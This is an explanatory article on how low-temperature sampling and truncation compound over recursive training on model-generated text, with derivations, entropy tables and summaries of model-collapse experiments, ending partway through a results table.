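# Temperature Decay in Recursive Training: How Low-Entropy Outputs Reshape Later Models, and Whether Lost Diversity Is a Safety Problem

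## Temperature, entropy and training on model output

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. A system then uses those probabilities to pick one piece, and most systems tilt the choice toward the likely ones. The main control for this tilt is a number called the temperature. Temperature decay in recursive training is the loss of variety that can build up when each new model trains on text that an earlier model wrote at a low temperature. In laboratory loops with small models, the loss can be large within ten rounds, though some designs largely avoid it. It is much less clear how much this affects commercial training, or whether a less varied model is dangerous or only less interesting.

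### Logits, softmax and temperature

Models work on tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, its logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

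Temperature (T) enters as a divisor. In the form that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give, each logit becomes $z_i/T$ before the softmax. Since $e^{z_i/T} = (e^{z_i})^{1/T}$, this amounts to raising every original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the results sum to one, which is how Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, write it:

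$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1, the model's token distribution is unchanged. Higher temperatures flatten it, and lower ones shift probability toward the more likely tokens. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. In the limit, the system always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

Sampling at a temperature below 1 shrinks the probabilities of the rarest tokens by the largest factor. Suppose one token has probability 50% and another 0.1% at T = 1, a ratio of 500 to 1. At T = 0.9 the ratio is about 1,000 to 1, and at T = 0.7 it is about 7,200 to 1.

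Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits, or in nats if the logarithms are natural. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or 1.49 bits. Three equally likely tokens would give the maximum, 1.58 bits, and a certain outcome gives zero. Temperature changes the example as follows.

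| T | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.519, 0.294, 0.187 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.415, 0.322, 0.263 | 1.56 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 reduces entropy by about 0.02 bits here, so a single round at that setting looks harmless. Any harm would come from repeated rounds.

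Perplexity is closely related to entropy. It is 2 raised to the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the tokens of some text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 12 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it faced 12 equally likely tokens. Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. They compute it on held-out human text to evaluate the model, in which case lower is better. They also compute it on the model's own output to describe that output, and a very low value is then a bad sign because it means the text is bland or looping.

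### Truncation and beam search

Lowering T makes rare tokens rarer but never impossible, while truncation removes them. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, the example above becomes (0.625, 0.375) and its entropy drops to 0.95 bits. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The number of tokens kept varies with the context, from one when the continuation is obvious to as many as a thousand when many continuations are plausible. Untruncated sampling, which many papers call pure sampling, uses T = 1 and removes nothing, so its samples follow the model's own distribution.

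Truncation excludes some of the tokens that human writers choose. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news, and counted how often the writer's actual next token fell outside the cutoff. It did so about 8% of the time at k = 50 or p = 0.9, and about 18% at k = 10. In a separate analysis with GPT-2, content words made up a disproportionate share of the excluded tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues also note that temperature alone removes no tokens, but sampling defaults can add truncation, so a run labelled "T = 0.7" may have cut off the tail as well.

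Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, say five. At each step it extends them with possible next tokens, scores every extension by the probability of the whole sequence, and keeps the best five. At the end it outputs the text with the highest score. Because beam search does not sample, it always produces the same text for a given prompt, and the model assigns that text unusually high probability. Its output is therefore low in entropy, like that of greedy decoding, even when no one has changed the temperature setting.

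### Why systems turn the randomness down

Untruncated sampling can produce poor text. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with each of several decoders from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 Large and compared them with human text. The perplexities below were measured with GPT-2 Large itself, and the goal is to match the human figure. The last column gives the share of passages that ended stuck repeating a phrase.

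| Source of text | Perplexity | Stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Untruncated sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Top-k, k = 40, with T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% |

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the poor results of untruncated sampling to an "unreliable tail". Tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability that is somewhat too high, and together they are sampled often enough to make a passage incoherent. Each bad token then becomes part of the context for the next. Lowering T or truncating suppresses the tail, but also suppresses good but unusual words.

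The exact figures come from an old and weak model, but Verine and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the asymmetry. They use two measures: precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible as real text, and recall, the share of real text that the model's output covers. In most contexts grammar and sense permit only a few tokens, but softmax gives every token some probability. Lowering T makes the unsuitable tokens less likely and so raises precision. Raising T makes them more likely. In the simplified case that Verine and colleagues analyze, recall typically rises a little at first as T increases, peaks, and then falls as more of the output becomes nonsense. Lowering the temperature is therefore a good way to increase precision, but raising it is a poor way to increase recall, so a developer who wants reliable output has good reason to lower it.

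### The recursive loop

None of this changes the model, which keeps its full distribution however cautiously a system samples from it. That is no longer true once the output becomes training data. The usual laboratory version of the loop has a plain form, which Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, write out as an algorithm:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained base model (that is, train it a little further) on human text. The result is generation 0.
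2. Give the current model the opening of each human document and let it write the continuation with a chosen decoder.
3. Fine-tune on these continuations to obtain the next generation.
4. Return to step 2.

In their runs on Wikipedia articles, each opening and each continuation was 256 tokens long. The openings were human-written in every round, so even a "fully synthetic" loop of this kind still uses some human text.

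Several choices in this scheme matter a great deal, including what happens to old data. Under replacement, each generation trains only on the newest synthetic text. Under accumulation, it also trains on all earlier data, including the original human data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argued for accumulation. Many experiments fall between the two, for instance by keeping a tenth of the human data or adding new human data each round.

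The theory broadly favors accumulation. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarizes it by saying that loss of variance is provably inevitable under replacement and that accumulation is stable in the long run. The claim about replacement is too sweeping. It holds for repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a fixed number of its own samples, but in other simple models replacement makes the error grow without limit without eliminating the variance.

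The other choice is which weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, each generation starts from. Drayson and colleagues fine-tune the original base model in every round, so only the data passes from one generation to the next, and the base model's broad knowledge of language keeps each generation closer to the same starting point. An experimenter can instead fine-tune each generation from the previous one, so changes in the weights add up along with changes in the data. Training every generation from scratch removes the base model's influence altogether. Two papers may both report "ten generations of recursive training" but differ in all these choices and in the decoder.

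### How model collapse entered the literature

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues coined the term "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion*, a May 2023 preprint, by analogy with "mode collapse", a fault in which an earlier family of image generators ends up producing only a handful of outputs. They had first chosen "model dementia", but they explained on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that they dropped it after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected.

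Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published a revised version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in *Nature* in July 2024. It distinguishes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, the rare events. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance.

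Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a set of Wikipedia articles. The model read blocks of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, and the next generation trained on that output. Generation 0 reached a perplexity of 34 on human test text. Later generations did 20 to 28 points worse when no human data was retained, but only slightly worse when a random 10% was kept. By generation 9, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits in different colors. The paper describes each training cycle as starting from a pretrained model, but also describes the best-performing model as the base for subsequent generations, so it is a little unclear how much the weights carried over.

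The decoder, a five-way beam search, matters for the question of temperature because it made every generation learn from text far more predictable than the model's own distribution. Yet Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three sources of error (finite samples above all, then the limits of the network and of the training procedure) and do not include the decoder. Their mathematical results do not need it, since a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own unbiased samples also shrinks to a point. The language results are harder to interpret because they combine the effects of the three errors with those of beam search.

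Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) dealt with the sampler more directly in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They trained image generators from scratch on the output of earlier ones and included an explicit "sampling bias" λ, where 1 means faithful sampling and lower values mean sampling closer to the most typical images. For a bell curve, λ is equivalent to temperature, since raising the density to the power 1/T multiplies the variance by T. When the generators were trained on purely synthetic images at λ = 1, both quality and diversity declined over the generations. With λ below 1, quality held up but diversity fell faster. The paper also describes the loops of Shumailov and colleagues as free of sampling bias, which is true of their simpler models but not of their language model, which used beam search.

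The standard account of model collapse now includes decoding settings. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists low temperature and tight truncation among the factors that remove rare events from a synthetic corpus before the next model is trained on it.

Researchers never settled on one definition of "collapse". *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) counts eight, a figure repeated in *Context Collapse* (2026). Three of them are any rise in error compared with training on real data, error that grows without bound, and variance that shrinks to zero. The 2025 paper uses linear regression to show how much a finding of collapse depends on the definition. Under accumulation, the regression meets only the first of these three definitions. Under replacement, its error grows without bound, so it meets the second, but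 its variance does not vanish, so it does not meet the third.

### What "low temperature" can refer to

"Temperature decay" can also refer to something unrelated, a schedule that lowers T within a single output and involves no retraining. For example, in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) lower T from 10 to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens, hoping to make the opening more diverse.

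"Low temperature" is used even more loosely. Strictly, it is a sampler setting, but people also use it to describe a model whose own distribution is sharp, so that even untruncated sampling yields predictable text, or text that merely looks uniform. These three do not always occur together. Wu and colleagues found that chat models' book reviews were much more uniformly positive than human reviews of the same books, and raising T as high as 1.5 did not eliminate the difference. The narrowness came from the models rather than from a sampler setting. Conversely, Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that text generated with low entropy does not always score low on lexical variety, because the result depends on what the score counts.

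It can be impossible to tell from text alone whether it came from a sharper model or a lower sampling temperature. The three-token model from the start, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, produces tokens in proportions of 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105 when sampled at T = 0.5. A different model with exactly those probabilities produces the same stream at T = 1. A new model that learns perfectly from the first model's output will also have those probabilities, so the effect of generation 0's temperature setting is now part of generation 1's weights. Sampling generation 1 at T = 0.5 then sharpens the distribution again.

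## How a small cut in temperature compounds over generations

Suppose that every generation writes its training text at the same temperature T, without truncation, and that the next model learns that text perfectly. Let $p_0$ be generation 0's next-token distribution in some context. The text that generation 0 writes follows $p_0^{1/T}$, rescaled to sum to one, and generation 1 takes over this distribution as its own. Sampling generation 1 at T raises the probabilities to the power 1/T once more, so generation 2 ends up with $p_0^{1/T^2}$. After g generations:

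$$p_g(i) = \frac{p_0(i)^{1/T^g}}{\sum_j p_0(j)^{1/T^g}}$$

Generation g therefore has an effective temperature of $T^g$. Rescaling the probabilities at each generation doesn't change this, because it multiplies all the probabilities in a context by the same constant, which cancels at the next step. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) state as a lemma that temperatures applied one after another multiply. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) applies this rule to a recursive loop and proves that at any T below 1, entropy falls with every generation unless all tokens were equally likely at the start.

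Each generation multiplies the gap between two tokens' logits by 1/T, so the effect grows like compound interest. At T = 0.9, the gap grows by 11% per generation and reaches 2.87 times its original size after ten generations. Two tokens with equal probabilities have no gap, so they stay equal however long the loop runs.

In the three-token example with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), ten generations at T = 0.9 give an effective temperature of 0.35 and probabilities of about (0.77, 0.18, 0.06). Entropy drops from 1.49 to 0.97 bits.

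| Generation | Effective temperature, T = 0.9 | Entropy (bits) | Effective temperature, T = 0.7 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.49 | 1 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.46 | 0.70 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.32 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.03 | below 0.000001 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.0008 | 0 |

The first generation at T = 0.9 lowers entropy by only 0.02 bits, but ten generations lower it by more than twenty times as much. Sampling generation 10 at 0.9 applies the factor an eleventh time and produces text at an effective temperature of 0.31. At T = 0.7, one generation lowers the effective temperature as much as 3.4 generations at 0.9. By generation 10, the second token has a probability of about one in 70 million, so sampling from the model is practically the same as greedy decoding from generation 0.

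### Single tokens and whole texts

The derivation treats each context separately. Generation 1 learns what to predict after a given string of words from the tokens that followed it in the training text, and those tokens were sampled at the lower temperature. The lower temperature also changes how often each string appears, but with unlimited data this does not affect what the model learns to predict after the strings that appear.

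The probability of each token goes from p to $p^{1/T^g}$, rescaled, but the probability of a complete text does not follow the same rule. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the belief that it does a common misconception. A variant of their example shows the difference. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 40% of the time and with B 60% of the time. Only one ending can follow A, while three equally likely endings can follow B. Each complete B text therefore has a probability of 20%, and the A text, at 40%, is the single most likely text.

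Ten generations of token-by-token sampling at T = 0.9 turn the 40–60 split at the first token into about 24–76, which reduces the A text's probability from 40% to 24%. Raising the probabilities of the four complete texts to the same power would instead increase it to 71%. As the effective temperature approaches zero, token-by-token sampling eliminates the A text and leaves the three B texts equally likely, while raising the probabilities of complete texts leaves only the A text. Ordinary sampling at a low temperature thus moves the loop toward the texts that greedy decoding would produce, which need not be the most probable ones.

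*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling. Token-by-token sampling rescales the probabilities at every step, by an amount that depends on the text so far, whereas tempering whole texts rescales them only once. The two methods agree only if the product of the step-by-step rescaling factors is the same for every text. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives the size of the gap for any two candidate tokens. The gap depends on the difference in Rényi entropy, a generalized form of entropy, between what can follow each token. In the example, A has one possible ending, so the entropy after it is zero, while B has three equally likely endings and therefore higher entropy. This is why whole-text tempering favors A so much more than token-by-token sampling does.

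Shumailov and colleagues used beam search in their language experiment. Beam search ranks partial texts by their total probability, so the formula $T^g$ does not describe a loop that uses it.

### Truncation removes what tempering only shrinks

Tempering never removes a token outright, no matter how many generations pass. The 0.1% token from the earlier example starts out 500 times less likely than the 50% token and becomes about 55 million times less likely after ten generations at T = 0.9. A finite training set would almost never contain it by then. In the ideal case, however, its probability is still above zero and the process is reversible, because sampling generation 10 at a temperature of 2.87 would reproduce generation 0 exactly.

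Truncation is irreversible because no later temperature can restore a token with zero probability. It also reduces entropy in cases where lowering the temperature has no effect. In Srivastava's example, a sampler that keeps 20 of 100 equally likely tokens removes 2.3 bits of entropy in one round, while lowering the temperature would leave the distribution unchanged.

With perfect learning at T = 1, repeated top-k sampling removes tokens only in the first round, because only k tokens remain after that. Top-p sampling keeps removing tokens in later rounds, because after rescaling, the least likely remaining tokens again make up the last few percent of the distribution. At p = 0.9, this stops only when every remaining token has a probability above 10%, so no context can end up with more than nine possible tokens.

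A real network does not quite reach this point. Zhang and colleagues note that softmax gives a token zero probability only if its logit is minus infinity. Training on truncated text keeps lowering the logits of the missing tokens, but after any finite amount of training they still have some probability.

### When the dataset only grows

All of this assumes replacement, in which each generation sees only the newest text. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, analyze accumulation, which many theoretical results treat as the safe option. Their loop runs as follows:

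1. Train a model on a starting set of external data.
2. Sample one output from the model at temperature T.
3. Add the output to the dataset and retrain on everything.
4. Return to step 2.

The outputs come from a finite list and can stand for tokens, sentences or broad categories of text. The analysis also covers loops that add several outputs before each retraining, as long as the number added each time is bounded.

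The theorems need two assumptions. One is that the trained model's probabilities always stay within a small distance δ of the frequencies in the dataset. The other concerns the sampler, which must vary smoothly and keep the outputs in the same order of probability. It must also change the unevenness of any group of outputs in a consistent direction. For a group I, Marchi and colleagues measure unevenness as

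$$V_I(\theta) = \frac{\max_{i \in I} \theta_i - \min_{i \in I} \theta_i}{\sum_{i \in I} \theta_i}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probability of output i. The measure is zero when all members of the group are equally likely. For the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), V is 0.3 for the whole group and 0.2 for the last two outputs alone. Sampling at T = 0.5 raises these values to 0.55 and 0.38. Marchi and colleagues prove that softmax temperature meets the requirement: T below 1 increases V for every group that is not already even, T above 1 decreases it, and T = 1 leaves it unchanged.

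Let $\theta$ now be the frequencies in a dataset of k items, and let τ be the effect of temperature. Adding one more output changes the frequencies by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{U + \varepsilon + [\tau(\theta) - \theta]}{k+1}$$

Here U is sampling noise, which averages to zero, and ε is the error from imperfect learning. The remaining term, $\tau(\theta) - \theta$, is the systematic shift caused by temperature, and its direction determines the outcome.

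At T = 1 the pull vanishes. If the learning errors also average to zero, the frequencies form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present one. They still change at random, but the steps shrink so quickly that the total drift stays finite, and a larger starting dataset makes it smaller. The original distribution can therefore survive indefinitely. Marchi and colleagues compare this to a marginally stable system, which any small, persistent error can destabilize. If several models share the dataset, all of them would have to sample at T = 1, which Marchi and colleagues consider especially unlikely on the public web.

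When T is above 1, each generation tends to make the output probabilities more equal. The model ends up almost never producing some outputs and producing the others about equally often, which is the "heat death" of the title. Any output can become one of the rare ones, because the equalizing effect weakens as a probability nears zero and small errors can keep it there. A larger starting dataset makes an even distribution more likely.

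Below T = 1, the outputs' shares of the dataset tend to become less even, and with high probability at least one member of any group of outputs shrinks to almost nothing. The theorem also applies to groups of two, so one of any two outputs will, with high probability, nearly disappear. With perfect learning, a single output eventually dominates the dataset from almost every starting point, except for exact ties.

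Accumulation is therefore stable in the long run only if the sampler is faithful. At any temperature other than 1, however close, the theorems predict that the dataset loses its original distribution. But they apply only in the limit of unlimited data and don't show how fast the loss happens.

### How slow the drift is

The update rule allows an estimate. Steps of size 1/k add up to about ln k, so over long stretches the frequencies follow the equation $d\theta/dt = \tau(\theta) - \theta$ with t = ln k. The figures below are illustrative and were derived from this limiting equation, not reported by Marchi and colleagues.

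Take two outcomes with probabilities 1/2 + x and 1/2 − x, where x is small. Tempering multiplies a small imbalance by 1/T, so the pull on x is (1/T − 1)x, which gives

$$x \propto k^{\,1/T - 1}$$

At T = 0.9 the exponent is 1/9, so doubling the imbalance takes about $2^9 = 512$ times as much data. A corpus of two trillion tokens, the size Marchi and colleagues cite for Meta's Llama 2, would have to grow to about a quadrillion. Moving from a 51–49 split to a 60–40 split would take more than a billion times the original data. At T = 0.7, five times the data is enough to double the imbalance.

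Under replacement at T = 0.9, the same small imbalance doubles in about seven generations and nearly triples in ten, whatever the size of the dataset. If each generation instead adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start, the imbalance grows by about a quarter over ten generations.

Nearly equal outcomes diverge the slowest, and rare ones lose share much faster. By the same equation, a token at 0.1% beside two tokens at about 50% loses half its share once the dataset has grown roughly fourfold at T = 0.9. Because the human examples never leave the dataset, the token's share can fall no faster than in proportion to 1/k, even if no model ever produces it again. Accumulation slows the loss a great deal in practice, but less for rare alternatives than for common ones.

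### Thinner tails and slower learning

Losing rare items matters most if later models still need to learn them. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) study this in *A Tale of Tails* using scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data.

Their simplest learner memorizes items, which may stand for facts or skills. Item i appears with probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, so a few items are common and very many are rare. The learner gets an item right if it saw that item at least once in training. After N examples of real data, its error is proportional to $N^{-c}$, where c = 1 − 1/β.

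Truncation cuts off the tail at some rank r. The error then becomes proportional to

$$N^{-c} + r^{-(\beta - 1)}$$

The second term does not depend on N, so more synthetic data stops helping once N reaches about $r^\beta$. With β = 1.5 and a cutoff at the thousandth item, the plateau begins at roughly 32,000 examples. After that, additional examples repeat items the learner has already been trained on.

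A low temperature narrows the tail instead. It changes β to β/T, so rare items become rarer, and the error falls as $N^{-cT}$. (The main text of the paper attributes narrowing to temperatures above 1, but its formula and proof imply temperatures below 1, and its simulations use 0.9.) The error keeps falling as data is added, but more slowly. The effective temperature after g generations is $T^g$, so the formula implies an exponent of $cT^g$. For β = 1.5, halving the error takes 8 times as much real data, about 10 times as much text from a single round at T = 0.9, or about 390 times as much text after ten rounds. For any realistic amount of data, a narrowed tail can therefore slow learning almost as much as a missing one.

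Dohmatob and colleagues isolated the effect of temperature in a toy model that predicts each token from the one before. Without tempering or truncation, error rose mildly over the generations because of finite samples. At a temperature of 0.9, the deterioration was strong. They also ran a recursive training loop with Llama 2 7B on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages, in which the model read 96 tokens and wrote the next 32. The first synthetic dataset was still useful for training, but the second was markedly less so. Because that experiment combined a temperature of 0.9 with top-p at 0.9, we can't tell how much of the damage came from each.

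### How far real training departs from the formula

No real model learns its training text exactly, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether temperatures still multiply over one round of training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on its own unchecked solutions to about 10,000 programming problems. They sampled the solutions at temperatures from 0.5 to 2 and tested the resulting models at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Without truncation, the product of the two temperatures accounted for 75% of the variation in how often the model solved a problem on the first attempt. Truncating the training samples broke this pattern, as the theory would predict. The support for the formula is indirect because the study measured accuracy rather than entropy, and a single round cannot show whether small departures from the formula build up.

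Srivastava ran nine generations with GPT-2 and found that imperfect training flattened the model's predictions enough to cancel a very slight cut in temperature. If learning were exact, the entropy of the predictions would stay the same at T = 1 and fall at any lower temperature. Instead, the average next-token entropy on human text rose by 0.75 bits at T = 1, and the break-even point was near 0.98. At T = 0.7, every measure of entropy that Srivastava computed from the generated text fell. Errors can also reduce diversity, since finite samples lose rare tokens even at T = 1.

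The temperature can also vary between rounds. The effective temperature is then the product of all the values used, so in the ideal case a round at 1.11 undoes a round at 0.9. Some training methods use a higher temperature to increase entropy. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026), for example, trains a model to imitate its own distribution at a temperature above 1. Zhang and colleagues searched over temperatures and got their best results by sampling the training solutions at T = 2, keeping only the ten most likely tokens at each step. Their analysis shows that entropy can still fall when the temperature is above 1, because truncation can remove more entropy than the higher temperature adds.

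The result also depends on which outputs people and filters select for the next training set. In the simplest extension of the formula, each round multiplies a token's probability by the rate at which the filter keeps it, and the next round's low temperature amplifies that preference along with the existing differences in probability. In the earlier example with tokens at 50% and 30%, the first pulls steadily ahead at T = 0.9 without a filter. If a filter keeps the second 10% more often, the second overtakes it by generation 10. The loop still narrows, but toward the token the filter keeps more often instead of the one that was most likely in generation 0.

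The last assumption is that no human text enters after the start. If a fixed share of every training set is human text, a token's probability cannot fall below that share of its original value. For example, if the share is a tenth, a token that starts at 0.1% stays at 0.01% or more. The theorems of Marchi and colleagues hold only when the inflow of external data is limited. In the memorizer of Dohmatob and colleagues, any constant share of real data eventually ends the plateau, but the number of examples this takes is inversely proportional to the share. With 2% real data, the plateau in the example above would last until about 1.6 million examples. Their Llama 2 loop also degraded much less when they mixed 2% of the original text into every round.

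## Other reasons a self-trained model sharpens

At T = 1 without truncation, the formula $T^g$ predicts no change over any number of generations. The outputs of real training loops can still narrow at that setting, for reasons that an experimenter can easily mistake for an effect of temperature.

### Finite samples

Suppose generation 0 writes N tokens in some context by untruncated sampling, and generation 1 takes the observed frequencies as its own probabilities. One measure of how narrow a distribution has become is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws give the same token:

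$$S = \sum_i p_i^2$$

S equals 1 when only one token is possible, so 1 − S measures the variety that remains. The new probability of token i has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)/N$. The expected square of a random number is its squared mean plus its variance, so the expected collision probability after one generation is

$$E[S'] = \sum_i \left(p_i^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N}\right) = S + \frac{1-S}{N}$$

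Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

$$E[1-S'] = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)(1-S)$$

On average, each generation multiplies the remaining variety by 1 − 1/N. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple next-token model, and *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, gives the same kind of decay for genetic variation in a population of fixed size.

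For the three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, S is 0.38 and the remaining variety is 0.62. Ten generations lower the variety to 0.56 on average with N = 100, and to 0.22 with N = 10. With perfect learning and unlimited data, ten generations at T = 0.9 would lower the variety to 0.38. Finite sampling alone would cause the same average loss over ten generations if N were about 21.

The two causes also differ in which token gains. At T = 0.9, the 50% token gains in every loop. With finite samples, each token's expected probability stays where it started, and which token gains is random. If the loop runs long enough, one token takes over completely. Seddik and colleagues prove that each token's chance of taking over equals its original probability, so the 20% token takes over in one loop out of five. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes this as genetic drift.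 Nothing selects against rare forms, but they can disappear by chance, and a model that gives unseen words zero probability can never recover them.

How fast this happens depends on the number of training examples for a single context, which is N in Seddik and colleagues' analysis. The expected time until only one token remains is between roughly N and N² generations, and their simulations came out near the lower end. Since most contexts in a large corpus are rare, they expect collapse in any one context to be fairly quick.

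Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, consider the frequencies of words in the whole corpus instead and conclude that forgetting is slow. If a word appears c times in the original corpus, the probability that it survives k generations is at least

$$1 - e^{-c/k}$$

A word that occurs 100 times has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving ten generations and at least a 63% chance of surviving a hundred. A word that occurs once is guaranteed only about a 10% chance of surviving ten. The theory covers single-word frequencies, but it also matched results from a loop of n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. Each generation in that loop produced a million tokens.

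The two conclusions are compatible. A common word is safe in a large corpus, but an unusual continuation of an uncommon phrase may disappear in a few rounds. Neural networks reduce this loss because they do not learn each context separately. In the experiments in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), networks gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they collapsed more slowly than expected from pure sampling. They also preserved spurious items.

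Training on more text per round reduces the diversity lost to finite sampling, but not the diversity lost to low temperature. In a corpus of a million tokens, a token with a probability of 0.1% appears about a thousand times, so sampling noise will almost never eliminate it within ten generations. But at T = 0.9, ten generations would nearly eliminate that token in a context where another token has a probability of 50%, even if each model learned the previous model's output distribution perfectly.

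### Why exact samples exert no average pull

Training a neural network changes its weights a little with each batch of examples, rather than simply copying the examples' frequencies. When the model generated those examples itself by sampling at T = 1 without truncation, these changes cancel on average.

The cancellation is easiest to see in the logits. Each training token raises its own logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. A token with probability 0.2 appears one time in five, which raises its logit by 0.8 units. The other four times, its logit falls by 0.2 units. The average change is zero. In general, for a model with weights θ,

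$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0$$

The last step holds because probabilities always sum to 1. The same argument works whether y is a token or a complete answer.

If the sampler changes the distribution, the pushes on the logits no longer cancel. The average push on each token's logit is then the token's share of the text minus the model's own probability for it. In the three-token example at T = 0.5, the average pushes are +0.158, −0.063 and −0.095. Truncation has a similar effect. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) uses this argument to show that self-training does not have to sharpen a model.

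This is consistent with the finite-sample result that variety falls at T = 1, because entropy can fall even when the probabilities don't change on average. Suppose two tokens start at 50–50 and are equally likely to move to 60–40 or 40–60. Neither token gains on average, but entropy falls in both cases.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to repeated self-training. A single step can raise entropy, for instance when the model samples something rare. But entropy cannot rise on average over the possible samples if it is a concave function of the weights along every possible update, meaning that it curves downward as in the 50–50 example. This condition can fail, because entropy is always concave in the probabilities but not always in the weights.

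Huang and colleagues also reversed the training signal, so that every sampled output became less likely. The average update is still zero, and the theory still predicts that expected entropy will fall, even though penalizing common outputs most often would seem to raise it. The predicted increases are more frequent, but occasional large drops outweigh them. The experiment produced these large drops.

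The size of the effect depends on how closely each generation fits its sample. As a simple illustration, suppose the probabilities move only a fraction η of the way toward the observed frequencies. The same derivation then gives a factor of

$$1 - \frac{\eta^2}{N}$$

With one sampled answer per question (N = 1), a perfect fit (η = 1) would remove all variety in one round, while η = 0.1 would remove only 1%. Training on the same answers again increases η.

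### A loop at T = 1 that sharpened anyway

Sumit and colleagues tested these ideas on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. In each round, the current model answered the same 3,000 general-knowledge questions once each, in at most 32 tokens, at T = 1 and top-p = 0.95. They then fine-tuned the model with two passes over its own unchecked answers, and the weight changes carried over to the next round. They ran five rounds and repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

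The average entropy per token of the model's own answers fell 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. The temperature was 1 throughout, but the loop differed from the ideal case in two other ways.

One reason was that the model trained on its answers twice. The first pass moved the model toward those answers, so they were no longer samples from its current distribution. The second pass moved it further toward the one answer it had happened to give to each question.

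The other departure was truncation with top-p at 0.95, which means the sampler always picks the most likely token if its probability is at least 95%. This applied to 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds. The sampler preserved 81% of the model's entropy at first but only 64% by the end, because truncation removes a larger share of the entropy when the model is sharper.

Sumit and colleagues then changed these choices separately and together:

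| Training loop | Entropy kept per round | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 (standard) | 79.5% | 3 |
| Two passes, no truncation | 85.6% | 1 |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p 0.95 | 88.1% | 3 |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 94.4% | 3 |
| One pass, no truncation | 100.3% | 1 |

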